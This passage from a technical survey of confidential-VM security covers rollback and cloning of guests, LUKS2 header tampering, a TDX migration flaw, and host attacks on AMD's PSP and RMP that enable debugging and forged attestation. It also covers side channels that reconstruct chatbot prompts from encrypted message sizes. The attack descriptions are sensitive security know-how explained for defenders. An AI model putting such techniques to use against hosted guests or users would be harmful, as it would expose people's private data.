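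The fault did not defeat Donenfeld's check, which uses RDRAND, but it endangered software that called a short form of RDSEED directly and relied on the result. For example, a 256-bit key built from eight 32-bit results might have contained several blocks of zeros. Guest programs are safer getting random numbers from the kernel, which mixes its sources, than reading a single source themselves.

### What a verifier can check

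As with Secure AVIC, the launch measurement reflects whether Secure TSC is on, so a verifier can reject an SEV-SNP guest that started without it. A verifier doesn't need this check for TDX because every TDX guest has the protected counter.

The verifier can use the measured kernel and its command line to check most of the rest, including that the kernel has the RDRAND requirement, that "no-kvmclock" is present and that the guest does not count a bootloader's seed as random. AMD's attestation report also includes the microcode version, so an owner can refuse to send secrets to a Zen 5 server that lacks the RDSEED fix.

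An attestation report doesn't prove that the guest has the right date. The verifier's random number shows that the report is recent, but the guest may have produced it while its clock was wrong. A key server can deal with this by sending the current date with the secrets over the encrypted channel. The guest can then use its counter to keep time from that date, and use the round-trip time to judge how old the date might be.

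A verifier also can't test randomness from outside, because a good generator's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed, even if the host knows it. A key server could send extra random data, but the guest needs good random numbers to set up the encrypted channel that would carry it. So the guest has to rely on the processor for the first key it creates.

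## Can the guest know that it is the latest and only copy?

A guest with a protected counter can measure how long it has been running, but it can't tell whether it has run before or whether the host is running another copy of it. The launch measurement doesn't help, because every run of the same program from the same starting state produces the same hash. The host can restart a guest or run many copies at once, and every instance will obtain a genuine attestation report.

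### Five attempts and 1,000 restarts

Suppose a guest holds a customer's secret and releases it to anyone who enters the right four-digit PIN. The guest allows five attempts and then locks. If it counts the attempts only in memory, each restart gives the host five more, so 1,000 restarts let the host try 5,000 PINs, half of all those possible. Starting 1,000 copies at once would have the same effect and take less time.

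Writing the count to an encrypted disk isn't enough, because the host can put back a copy of the disk from before the first attempt. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar password check to illustrate this attack, called rollback. The paper also warns that if the guest tests a password before the new count has safely reached the disk, the host can crash the guest between the two steps and doesn't need to restore an old copy.

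*The Forking Way* (2024) distinguishes two ways to give a program conflicting histories, rollback and cloning. Suppose a program manages an account with a £100 balance and receives two payment requests of £80 each. Normally the first payment leaves £20, so the program rejects the second. In a rollback, the host restarts the program with the saved £100 balance after the first payment, so the second payment succeeds too. In cloning, the host starts a second copy of the program with the same £100 balance and sends one payment to each copy, so both succeed. In both cases the program follows its rules correctly every time it runs.

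### Replay of a running guest's memory

SEV-SNP stops the host's software from rolling back the memory of a running guest. According to Asad and colleagues, replaying old data causes a fault that the guest can catch. When the host moves a guest's pages to disk to free up memory, the PSP encrypts each page and records an authentication tag for it, so an older copy would not match the current record.

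*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) models these commands in Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols automatically. It proves several freshness properties, including that the firmware never encrypts twice with the same key and nonce (a number meant for a single use). The model leaves out memory encryption and the RMP, so the proofs cover only the PSP's interface.

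This protection ends when the guest stops. The PSP generates a new memory key for every guest it starts, even from an identical image, so the host can't load a stopped guest's encrypted memory into a new one. But the new guest starts with no record of the old one and depends on whatever the host gives it.

| What the host does | Does SEV-SNP prevent it? | What the owner has to add |
|---|---|---|
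| Puts old data back into a running guest's memory | Yes, against attacks by software | Nothing |
| Returns an old copy of a page it had moved to disk | Yes | Nothing |
| Restarts the guest from its image | No | A record of earlier runs, kept outside the host |
| Runs several copies | No | An outside party that admits only one |
| Restores an older disk | No | A record of the latest state, kept outside the host |

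### Telling copies apart

Under AMD's firmware specification, each SEV-SNP guest has a report ID that stays the same in all its attestation reports until the guest stops or migrates. Two copies therefore have different report IDs, but neither report shows that the other copy exists. To detect a second copy, a verifier would have to keep its own list of the IDs it had accepted.

A guest can ask the PSP for a key derived from a secret in the chip, for example to encrypt its disk, and can have the launch measurement mixed in. AMD's list of inputs to the key includes neither the report ID nor a counter. A restarted guest can therefore recover its disk, but any other copy with the same settings on the same chip can read it too.

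Virtual TPMs have a similar problem, according to Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026). A guest can have its TPM release the disk key only when the boot measurements match. But every virtual machine that starts from the same public image, with the same Secure Boot settings, has the same values in the commonly used registers. An attacker could boot that image with the victim's virtual TPM and their own login, and the TPM would release the key. Red Hat recommends releasing the key only during early boot, from a measured startup environment that nobody can log in to. For additional data disks, it suggests using a register whose value depends on the root disk's key, which ties the disks to one guest.

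### An old disk that passes every check

Linux's usual disk encryption hides the contents of a disk but does not detect changes to them. Red Hat notes that the default cipher lets an attacker restore individual 16-byte blocks to earlier values. The encryption leaves data in the same place on the disk, so an attacker with the same public image can often guess which blocks matter.

Authenticated encryption adds a tag to each sector, so the guest can detect data that it never wrote. But the tags are on the same disk, so the host can restore an old sector together with its old tag. Red Hat concluded in May 2026 that Linux had no good way to prevent this. Support for authenticated disk encryption was still labelled experimental, and the encryption is slow. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports that one variant cut a confidential VM's read speed from 6.56 to 4.11 GB per second.

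A running guest could detect a disk rollback by keeping hashes of the disk in private memory. It loses these hashes when it stops, and the host can crash it at any time. Chu and colleagues point out that the guest then cannot distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash, because the disk may also lack the latest writes after a crash.

Data that never changes is easier to protect because the measured image can include a hash of it, as with a read-only filesystem. The host can then supply an older version of the data only by booting an older image, which the verifier can refuse. This works for an operating system or fixed model weights, but not for a database or a count of attempts.

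### Disk metadata that the guest accepts

LUKS2, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks, does not authenticate its header, so the host can also tamper with that. The header names the cipher and holds the disk's key, encrypted with a passphrase. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes the consequences for eight confidential computing systems.

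LUKS2 accepted a "null" cipher, which returns data unchanged. If the host named it in the header, the guest opened the disk without an error, trusted whatever the host had put there and wrote its own secrets to it unencrypted. If the host also used the null cipher for the encrypted key, any passphrase would open the disk. The launch measurement remained correct because the guest was running the code its owner had approved.

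Trail of Bits found the first case on 8 October 2025 and published on 30 October. By then, seven of the eight projects had patches. The eighth, Confidential Containers, said the affected code was not in production use. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* rates the flaw in Constellation, one of the eight projects, 8.3 out of 10. Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws.

The maintainers of cryptsetup, the program that opens these disks, replied that LUKS was not meant to provide integrity in this setting and that older disks need the null cipher. Version 2.8.1 rejects that cipher for the encrypted key if the passphrase isn't empty, but still allows it for the data. A host that has read a genuine header for the guest's passphrase can therefore still carry out the attack if the guest doesn't do its own check of the header.

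The guest must first copy the header into private memory to avoid a double fetch. It can then verify an authentication code over the whole header, allow only certain settings, or include the header in its attestation. Trail of Bits prefers the authentication code because it detects any change. But the code doesn't prevent rollback, since an old header still has a valid code. The host could restore a header from before the owner removed a compromised passphrase.

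### Monotonic counters

To detect rollback after a restart, a guest needs to compare its disk with a record that the host can't set back. The simplest such record is a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) outlines how systems such as Memoir, ROTE and Nimble use one:

1. The program hashes every object in its state and combines the hashes into a single digest.
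2. It joins the digest to the counter's current value, then hashes and signs the result. This signature marks the official latest state.
3. After a restart, the program checks the state it reads from disk against the signature and the counter. If the counter stands at 42, a state signed at 41 is out of date.

Memoir uses a TPM to detect rollback, and Intel's SGX offered monotonic counters. According to Sommer and colleagues, the SGX counters take 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wear out within days under heavy use. Confidential VMs have no hardware counter. A virtual TPM doesn't help if the host stores its state, since the host can roll back that state too.

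### Quorums and replicated disks

Other systems keep the record on several machines. In ROTE, SGX enclaves on different servers maintain counters for one another. In Nimble, a coordinator saves each update and has three protected programs, called endorsers, confirm it. If two of three such machines must confirm every new state, any two that the guest queries after a restart will include at least one that has a record of the latest state, unless the host has made that machine lose it.

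Nimble requires changes to the application. Chu and colleagues report that adapting the file system HDFS took three person-months. Nimble's designers also grouped 100 writes into each update for speed, which let the host undo writes the application already considered permanent.

Rollbaccine, built by Chu and colleagues, works with unmodified applications. It sits below the file system and copies every disk write to one or more backup machines, which are also confidential VMs. It waits for the backups only when the application has asked for a write to be permanent. It keeps hashes of the disk in private memory, and a restarted guest retrieves them from a backup, along with correct copies of any data the host has altered. On SEV-SNP machines in Azure, it reduced speed by at most 19% on most tests. On a simulated mail server that constantly forces writes to disk, throughput fell by 71%.

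Rollbaccine can recover lost data only if enough backups survive. That is a reasonable assumption if machines fail independently, but a malicious provider that runs all of them can stop them together. The guest would still detect the rollback and refuse to continue, so the provider could deny service but couldn't make the guest accept old data, which is sufficient for the PIN example.

CVM-Store (October 2026) instead relies on an outside counter service, which the owner has to trust. It groups writes into periods called epochs and registers each epoch with the service. A crash loses at most one epoch in the stricter mode and at most two in the faster mode. A guest that limits PIN attempts would therefore have to register each attempt before replying, or the host could crash it and get the unregistered attempts back.

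CVM-Store wrote large files at about 1% below the disk's full speed and read them at 1% to 19% below it. Applications have to use its own programming interface, which replaces whole objects and can't edit a file in place, so it suits model weights and logs better than it suits an ordinary database.

### Two copies at once

A counter does not necessarily stop cloning. *No Forking Way* (2023) explains that cloning works even on a program safe from rollback, if the host runs two copies at the same time between two updates of the saved state. Both copies load the latest state and pass the check, then serve different users. ROTE itself is vulnerable to cloning while its group of enclaves is being set up.

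In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) studied the designs of 72 SGX applications and judged 14 vulnerable to cloning, including three that used monotonic counters against rollback. Nine of the 14 were databases or key-value stores, where the host can use clones to show two users different versions of the same data. In two privacy services, the host could split users among copies, leaving each user with fewer others to hide among.

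These figures come mostly from reading papers and documentation, and the sample left out 55 projects with too little documentation to assess. SGX protects single programs, so the proportion may differ for confidential VMs. The cause is the same, but more copies may be possible with confidential VMs. SGX ties its storage keys to one machine, so clones can run only on that machine. If a key server gives a disk key to any confidential VM with the right measurement, the host can run clones on any number of servers.

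Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect copies of itself from the way they compete for the processor's cache. It can't detect a copy on another server.

A more general solution is an outside key service that tracks instances. It could record the report ID of the guest it has admitted and refuse keys to any other. When that guest appears to crash, however, the host may only have paused it or cut off its network, and could run it alongside its replacement. Rollbaccine handles this by giving each restarted machine a new identity and excluding the old machine from the group before the new one starts. CVM-Store requires the owner to attest every restarted guest and supply its keys again, and its counter service rejects cloned copies.

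Briongos and colleagues object that trusted third parties are hard to find in practice. The objection is weaker for confidential VMs, whose owners usually need a key server outside the host anyway. That server also has to record which guest is current, so it must itself be protected against rollback.

### How migration works on AMD

Providers move running virtual machines (VMs) between servers for maintenance. For an ordinary VM, the two hypervisors copy the memory. A confidential VM needs a component outside the host's control to decide where it may move and ensure that it doesn't keep running on both servers.

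On SEV-SNP this is the job of a migration agent, which is itself a confidential VM. AMD describes the process as follows:

1. The host binds an agent to the guest at launch. The guest's policy must allow this.
2. To move the guest, the host has the PSP encrypt all its memory for transport.
3. The agent asks the PSP for the guest's context, which includes its keys, policy and launch measurement. In the standard procedure, the PSP then makes the guest unable to run on the old server.
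4. The agent sends the context to a trusted place, such as another agent on the new server.
5. The agent there has the local PSP import the context. The PSP assigns a new report ID, and the host loads the memory.

AMD doesn't specify how the agent should check the destination or protect the transfer, so the owner relies on the agent to reject insecure servers. The owner also relies on it not to import the same context twice, because a second import would clone the guest with its memory intact.

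The attestation report shows whether the policy allows a migration agent, and gives the agent's report ID if there is one. AMD advises verifiers to check the agent's report too. The launch measurement stays the same when the guest migrates, but the report also identifies the current chip and the firmware version at launch or import. A verifier that checked the guest only before migration will not see that the chip or firmware version has changed.

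Even a new report may mislead. Paradžik and colleagues found that messages between a guest and the PSP are not tied to a particular machine. In their model, a cloud provider could use this to convince a third party that a guest was running on up-to-date firmware when it wasn't. They did not try the attacks on real hardware. They proposed small changes that would let verifiers detect a move to a vulnerable server.

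### Intel's migration TD

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain (TD), and its counterpart to AMD's agent is the migration TD. According to Swidowski and colleagues, the host starts a migration TD on each server. The two migration TDs check each other's TDX module and attestation evidence against a migration policy, which sets the minimum security versions and the permitted guest attributes. If the check succeeds, they exchange the keys that will protect the transfer.

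The guest keeps running while most of its memory moves. It then pauses briefly while the modules transfer the state of its processors, and resumes on the new server, sometimes before all its memory has arrived. TDX is designed to let only one instance of the guest run at any time. The guest takes no part in the migration and is unaware of it. A verifier can tell from the attributes in the attestation report whether a guest can be migrated.

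### The 2025 review and CVE-2025-30513

Google found five vulnerabilities in TDX 1.5 during a five-month review with Intel in 2025. That version had added 34,862 lines to the TDX module. Four of the flaws leaked the module's memory and scored between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 10 for severity. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, was the migration flaw that let a host make a protected guest debuggable. Intel (2026) scored it 7.9, or 8.4 on the newer version of the scale, in an advisory dated 10 February. The advisory also lists a sixth flaw, which Intel staff found.

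CVE-2025-30513 arose from a gap between checking a value and using it. When a guest arrives on a new server, the TDX module imports its fixed attributes and checks that debugging is off. The module could pause this import to let the host handle interrupts. During the pause, it still accepted the command that sets up a new guest. That command could overwrite the attributes, and the change remained even if the command failed. The import then resumed without checking the attributes again.

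With debugging on, the host could read the guest's private memory and the key protecting the transfer, even after the owner had verified the guest and sent it secrets. The host needed only one server, because it could start a migration, leave it unfinished and keep reading the guest's memory. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on real hardware by extracting the transfer key.

Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks the setup command once an import has begun, and distributed updated modules between September and December 2025. After the disclosure, Intel began a process that lets verifiers see whether a server has the update. The flaw affected only migratable guests, so until the fix was fully deployed, Google advised customers to check their attestation reports and make sure migration was disabled.

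Google did not review the migration TD, the program that checks the destination, because it was not considered ready, so the findings provide little evidence about its security. Swidowski and colleagues also warn that a badly configured policy could still allow a guest to be moved to a vulnerable server. Forbidding migration avoids both risks, but the guest must then restart whenever the provider takes its server down for maintenance, and each restart will need one of the defences against rollback.

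## Does the hardware boundary hold against the host that configures it?

Hardened drivers, a paravisor and a protected clock are of little use if the host can get past the processor's memory protection. On AMD servers, the untrusted host configures parts of the system that this protection depends on, including the routes data takes inside the processor. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published eight attacks in which a malicious host got past SEV-SNP's protections, mainly through software. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for seven of them.

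### The Reverse Map Table

The RMP, AMD's record of who owns each page, is a table with one entry for each 4 KB page of memory. When the host tries to write to a guest's page, the processor looks up the entry and blocks the write. A server with 1 TB of memory has about 268 million pages, so the table is too large to keep inside the processor. It is stored in main memory instead, and some of its entries cover the pages that hold it.

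The RMP can protect itself only after the PSP has filled in those entries correctly. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, describe how an AMD server starts:

1. The PSP starts before the main processor cores and sets up the routes to main memory.
2. The cores run the motherboard's firmware (UEFI, often called the BIOS), which sets up the routes to devices.
3. The hypervisor starts and asks the PSP to turn on SEV-SNP.
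4. The PSP writes the initial RMP, and the processor begins to enforce it.

The host controls steps 2 and 3. AMD treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted, like the hypervisor, and the launch measurement covers neither.

A host that gains control of the RMP can take over a guest through a single page. For each guest, the PSP keeps a guest context page containing the guest's policy and launch measurement. The PSP encrypts this page, but only the RMP stops the host from overwriting it. Even after the owner has verified the guest, the host can corrupt the policy so that it allows debugging, and the PSP will then decrypt the guest's memory on request. If the host instead copies in the measurement of a harmless guest, the PSP will sign a report describing software that the guest isn't running.

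A trusted layer inside the guest is no defence, because the RMP also holds the permissions that separate an SVSM from the guest kernel.

### Five attacks on the PSP's access to memory

A group at ETH Zurich found the following five attacks. Each let the host turn on debugging for a guest whose policy forbade it, and all except Staleus also produced forged attestation reports.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors | Success | AMD's fix |
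|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Always | Released |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Always, with retries for debug access | November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and 9135 | Always | November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 | Always | November and December 2025 |
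| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a PCIe device | EPYC 9135 | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | SEV firmware in August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |

*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploits a gap between two protections. While the PSP fills in the RMP, a barrier at the memory controller blocks writes from the main cores. But the barrier does not cover the cores' caches, so a write waiting in a cache could reach the table once the barrier lifted. The RMP checks did not stop this write because they apply when a core writes to its cache, not when the cache writes to memory. Overwriting 8 bytes was enough to compromise the whole table.

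AMD reproduced the problem and attributed it to a race condition, according to the advisory list of server maker MiTAC Computing, *Security Center*. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the flaw's severity as 6.0 out of 10. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed another flaw, rated 6.9, that could let a privileged attacker write to the RMP during the same start-up phase.

**Fabricked** exploits the Infinity Fabric, the interconnect between the smaller chips that make up an AMD server processor. The fabric routes each memory access either to main memory or to a device, such as a network card. The motherboard's firmware is supposed to have the routing settings locked before the operating system starts, but the PSP never checked that they were. The fabric also applied the device routes first to the PSP's accesses, even those meant for main memory. A malicious host could therefore divert the PSP's writes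 to an address with no device, where they disappeared. The start-up still finished without an error, and the RMP remained as the host had left it.

The PSP did check that the RMP lay in main memory and did not overlap any device's addresses, but this didn't help because the host could change the routes directly. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether device routes took priority by design or because of a hardware fault. They proposed that the PSP either check the lock or set it itself, and then rebuild its map of memory.

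In 1,006 trials, the host needed an average of 1.97 tries to turn on debugging, which took 1.59 milliseconds. The host could not read the encrypted policy, so it had to change it blindly, with a 50% chance of success each time. The guest could not detect the failed tries.

**BreakFAST** redirects the PSP's memory accesses to the Control Fabric, the part of the Infinity Fabric that holds the settings of the processor's components. The hypervisor may change only some of these settings, while the PSP may change them all. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, found that the hypervisor could move the addresses of internal devices and so affect where the PSP's accesses went. An ordinary write by the PSP could then change a protected setting to a value the host had chosen.

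Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a privileged component acts on behalf of an attacker who lacks its privileges. *BreakFAST* (2026), from XCA's website on interconnect attacks, identifies a second cause, which is that the PSP attached its full privileges to every memory access, including those that didn't need them. The attack turned off the IOMMU's protection of guest memory, after which any device capable of direct memory access could reach that memory.

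**Staleus** interferes with the caches rather than the routes. The processor normally ensures that every component sees the latest version of any data, even if that version is still in another component's cache. The hypervisor could switch this guarantee off for the PSP. The PSP then read outdated values from memory, and a core's cache could later overwrite what the PSP had written.

AMD and the researchers describe Staleus differently. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* warns of lost updates and corrupted data, and says that exploitation depends on a race that requires precise timing. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports that the attack always worked, without single-stepping or any particular program in the guest, and gave the host full access to the guest's memory.

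**Mior** diverts the PSP's writes to the memory of a graphics card under the attacker's control, which leaves part of the real RMP uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table. The researchers chose a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads its values back to check them, and the card could return what the PSP had written. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks* (2026), the researchers had modified the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. They consider Mior unrelated to Fabricked and its fix, and it also worked on firmware from before that fix.

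XCA describes Mior as a software-only attack, although it needs the extra card. That requirement is a small obstacle for a provider whose AI servers already contain GPUs. Mior also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory.

### StackWarp and Skyfall

Two other attacks exploit the processor cores and don't need to corrupt the RMP.

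*StackWarp*, published in January 2026 by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack that depends on simultaneous multithreading, which lets one physical core run two threads at once. The host can run its own code on one thread while a guest runs on the other. The researchers found an undocumented setting, shared by both threads, that turns part of the core called the stack engine on or off. The core did not synchronize this change properly between the threads, so the host could shift the guest's stack pointer by changing the setting. The stack pointer is the register that tells a program where to find its local data and the address to return to after a function. The guest then continued with the wrong data or jumped to the wrong place.

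The setting exists on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, and the attack worked on a fully patched Zen 5. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers reconstructed an RSA-2048 private key, bypassed password checks in OpenSSH and sudo, and ran their own code in a guest's kernel. Real attacks typically require privileged control of the server, which is why SecurityWeek considered them unlikely, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect guests from attackers with that control.

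Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google made public in November, leaks data but does not change it. If a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, the processor skips its usual cleanup and leaves behind the part of the guest's saved state that it had already copied into its cache. *SKYFALL* explains how the host can then read this data. To find cached data quickly, the processor uses a short hash of the data's address and starts working with the data before checking the full address. The host can choose one of its own addresses with the same hash and infer the guest's data from the effects on timing. AMD disclosed a group of related flaws in July 2025, but its earlier fixes left gaps.

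The researchers recovered a guest's saved registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not change a measured kernel unnoticed. The researchers say a host could instead single-step the guest until the key reached the registers, but their test did not demonstrate this. The evidence is therefore stronger for the leak of saved registers than for the theft of a key from an unmodified guest.

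AMD lists new microcode for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers platform firmware in November.

### The signing seed of a Milan chip

To stop a server with old, vulnerable firmware from passing as an updated one, SEV-SNP makes the key that signs attestation reports depend on the firmware version. Each chip holds a secret seed. For firmware with version number *v*, the chip calculates

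version secret = the seed, hashed 255 − *v* times

and uses the result to derive the signing key. Version 10 therefore receives the seed after 245 hashes. It can apply one more hash to obtain version 9's secret, but it can't reverse a hash to obtain version 11's. An attacker who takes over old firmware can sign reports for that version and earlier ones, but not for newer versions.

This protection fails if the attacker obtains the seed itself. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did so through software alone on an EPYC 7413, a processor from the Milan generation. They combined two flaws:

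- The first let them run their own code on the PSP. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware, but the chip does not check that it has decrypted the firmware correctly. An attacker who changed the decryption key could therefore change what the PSP ran. The fault is in code that AMD cannot replace after manufacture.
- The second exposed the seed, which the chip stores in fuses, switches that can be set only once. The chip stopped the PSP's firmware from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use write access to recover the seed.

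AMD disclosed the first flaw in 2021. Attackers can still install the vulnerable firmware, but AMD raised the version number so that keys from this firmware would no longer match those of updated servers. With the seed, Shen and Qin could sign reports for any version, even one AMD has not released. An attacker who has the seed from a single chip can also sign reports for a guest that runs elsewhere.

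AMD replied on 29 April that no action was necessary, because the attack starts by exploiting a flaw that was already public. But that flaw is permanent on Milan, and the version-dependent keys were AMD's defence against it. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check the decrypted firmware, which prevents the first step.

### What a verifier can rule out

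The attestation report gives a separate version number for each part of the PSP's software, and AMD publishes the minimum values that show whether a server has certain fixes. AMD lists the values for Fabricked in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) and those for BreakFAST in a bulletin (2026).

| Processors | Minimum for Fabricked | Minimum for BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan, Zen 3) | SNP firmware 29, with mitigation bit 4 | The same |
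| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | SNP firmware 28 | Bootloader 12 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | SNP firmware 5 | TEE component 2 |

A verifier has to check each version number separately on the newer processors, because a provider can load new SNP firmware on a running server without replacing the PSP's bootloader. The bootloader may therefore be old even when the SNP version is recent.

AMD's advisory for Staleus lists no such value. AMD shipped the fix in the same firmware packages as the BreakFAST fix, so a server that meets BreakFAST's minimum probably has both, but AMD does not promise this. Shen and Qin report that AMD also raised version numbers when it fixed RMPocalypse and StackWarp. For Mior and Skyfall, AMD has updated components whose versions appear in the report, so owners should be able to check for these fixes too.

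An owner can also use the guest's policy to forbid it from starting on a server that has simultaneous multithreading turned on. This blocks StackWarp whatever the microcode version, but the provider loses some capacity. The policy can also require the provider to turn off the processor's power readings. In response to PowerHooK, an attack that uses those readings to extract encryption keys, AMD pointed to a supported SEV-SNP configuration. A policy requiring ciphertext hiding would not have stopped Mior.

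These checks help only once a fix exists. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025, and server makers received fixes starting on 26 November. Until then, a vulnerable server could have the latest firmware and produce a normal report. Afterwards, owners who required the newest versions could have excluded vulnerable servers months before the flaw became public on 14 April 2026.

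The researchers point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, but in this threat model the provider may be the attacker.

Checking version numbers and policy bits does not protect against someone who has a Milan chip's seed, because that person can forge the whole report. The verifier can still refuse every Milan processor, since AMD's certificate for the signing key identifies the processor line, but this would exclude many servers run by honest operators.

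### What AMD's threat model includes

AMD accepted Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus as vulnerabilities and fixed them, but some of its severity ratings are modest. It rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10. For both Fabricked and Staleus, it recorded an effect on integrity but none on confidentiality, even though both attacks let the researchers turn on debugging and read the guest's memory. It rated the worse of BreakFAST's two flaws 8.5, which is more in line with the research because that flaw could let an attacker run code on the PSP itself.

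Fabricked and Mior both required a modified BIOS, which the researchers installed on a motherboard that accepts firmware not signed by its maker. Many motherboards reject such firmware, which is the obvious objection to both papers. The researchers reply that "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI, thus an attacker can modify the UEFI". Signature checks on a motherboard are not part of SEV-SNP, the board's maker is outside the trusted computing base, and large cloud providers often design their own boards.

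That reply is convincing if the attacker is the provider, but weaker if the attacker has escaped from a neighbouring virtual machine and controls only the hypervisor. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior also work only while SEV-SNP is starting, so such an attacker would have to restart it first. None of these attacks removes any protection from customers who already trust the hypervisor, including those who use AWS Nitro Enclaves.

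AMD may have more flaws of this kind to fix. XCA traces the interconnect attacks to a design from when the BIOS and hypervisor were trusted. Settings for the Infinity Fabric are spread across dozens of components, and the paper argues that nobody can test or formally verify all their combinations. Its results support this, since each attack had a different cause.

### Intel TDX and Arm CCA

Nobody has published an attack on TDX that misconfigures the processor's interconnect, partly because of TDX's design. TDX has no separate co-processor like the PSP, so Staleus does not apply to it. Intel also distrusts the motherboard's firmware, but it uses signed code and checks run on the main cores to confirm that the firmware has configured the platform correctly. Google's Project Zero examined the threat from malicious firmware and found no weakness in TDX.

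Researchers have also had less opportunity to examine Intel's hardware than AMD's. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's interconnect but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. Project Zero likewise found that missing specifications and source code made TDX harder to evaluate. AMD has published source code for the PSP's firmware and for setting up its processors, which helped the ETH Zurich group find these flaws. XCA leaves open whether Intel or Arm processors have a weakness similar to BreakFAST.

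TDX has also had serious flaws. One of them, the migration flaw from the 2025 review, gave the host the same debug access as the attacks on AMD. Physical attacks affect both designs, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* with a $159 device that discards memory writes and can be used to forge attestation reports on TDX.

There is even less evidence for Arm CCA. Its documents indicate that all software in the boot process will need a valid signature, which would keep malicious firmware from running early in the boot. Schlüter and colleagues had no Arm CCA hardware to test this on.

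## What the host learns from the traffic of an inference service

Even when the hardware keeps the host out of the guest's private memory, the host carries the guest's messages and manages its memory. If the guest runs a language model for other people, this reveals a good deal about what they ask. In 2026, two research teams recovered most of the prompt text from Intel TDX guests without decrypting anything.

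### What the network sees and what only the host sees

When a user's TLS connection ends inside the guest, nobody outside can read the messages. An internet provider or a café Wi-Fi operator can still see who is talking to whom, and the size and time of every message. The host sees the same things without the network's random delays, and it also sees how the guest uses the machine.

| Signal | Who sees it | What it can reveal |
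|---|---|---|
| Addresses at each end of a connection | Network and host | Who uses the service |
| Number, size and timing of messages | Network and host | How often someone uses it, the length of answers, often the topic |
| Disk reads | Host | Which parts of the model file the guest loads |
| VM exits | Host | When the guest needs a device or a timer |
| Page faults | Host | Which 4 KB pages of memory the guest is using |
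| State of the processor's caches | Host | Which 64-byte pieces of a page the guest has used |
| Transfers to the GPU | Host | When the guest sends work, and roughly how much |

### From message length to token length

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chat services usually send each token as soon as it is ready. TLS hides what a message contains but hardly changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

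size of the encrypted message = size of the original + a constant

The constant is easy to find. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was 102 bytes in DeepSeek's web chatbot. Suppose an answer begins "The patient has diabetes", and each word is a single token that includes any space before it. An observer sees messages of 105, 110, 106 and 111 bytes and subtracts 102 from each to get token lengths of 3, 8, 4 and 9.

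Those lengths fit "The patient has dementia" equally well, so the observer has to work out which text is most likely. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), who discovered this leak, trained another language model to turn sequences of lengths into sentences. They gave it the surrounding sentences as context and tuned it to the target assistant's writing style. Against ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, it accurately reconstructed 29% of the responses and identified the topic of 55%.

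Sending several tokens per message makes this harder but still leaks some information. DeepSeek's programming interface (API) added about 264 bytes per token, so a message of 804 bytes had to contain three tokens totaling 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264). Zhang and colleagues combined these totals with each message's token count and examples collected from the same service, and recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations, including the users' prompts. Those prompts followed templates, which probably made them easier to guess than free conversation, although the team also reports good results on samples unlike its training data.

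### Recognizing a topic

Someone monitoring a network may only want to know who is asking about a certain subject. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether encrypted traffic could reveal this, using the question of whether money laundering is legal. They put 100 versions of the question to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations using only the sizes and times of the encrypted messages.

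A classifier that found every such conversation without a false alarm would score 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98%. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Size usually revealed more than timing. With Mistral Large, for example, one type of classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from times alone.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find up to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because a single false alarm among the 11,716 unrelated questions would correspond to about four false alarms for every correct find, so only 19% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the figures conservatively,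 but their attack improved with more training data, and they did not test longer conversations, which probably leak more.

### Bursts of tokens and shared caches

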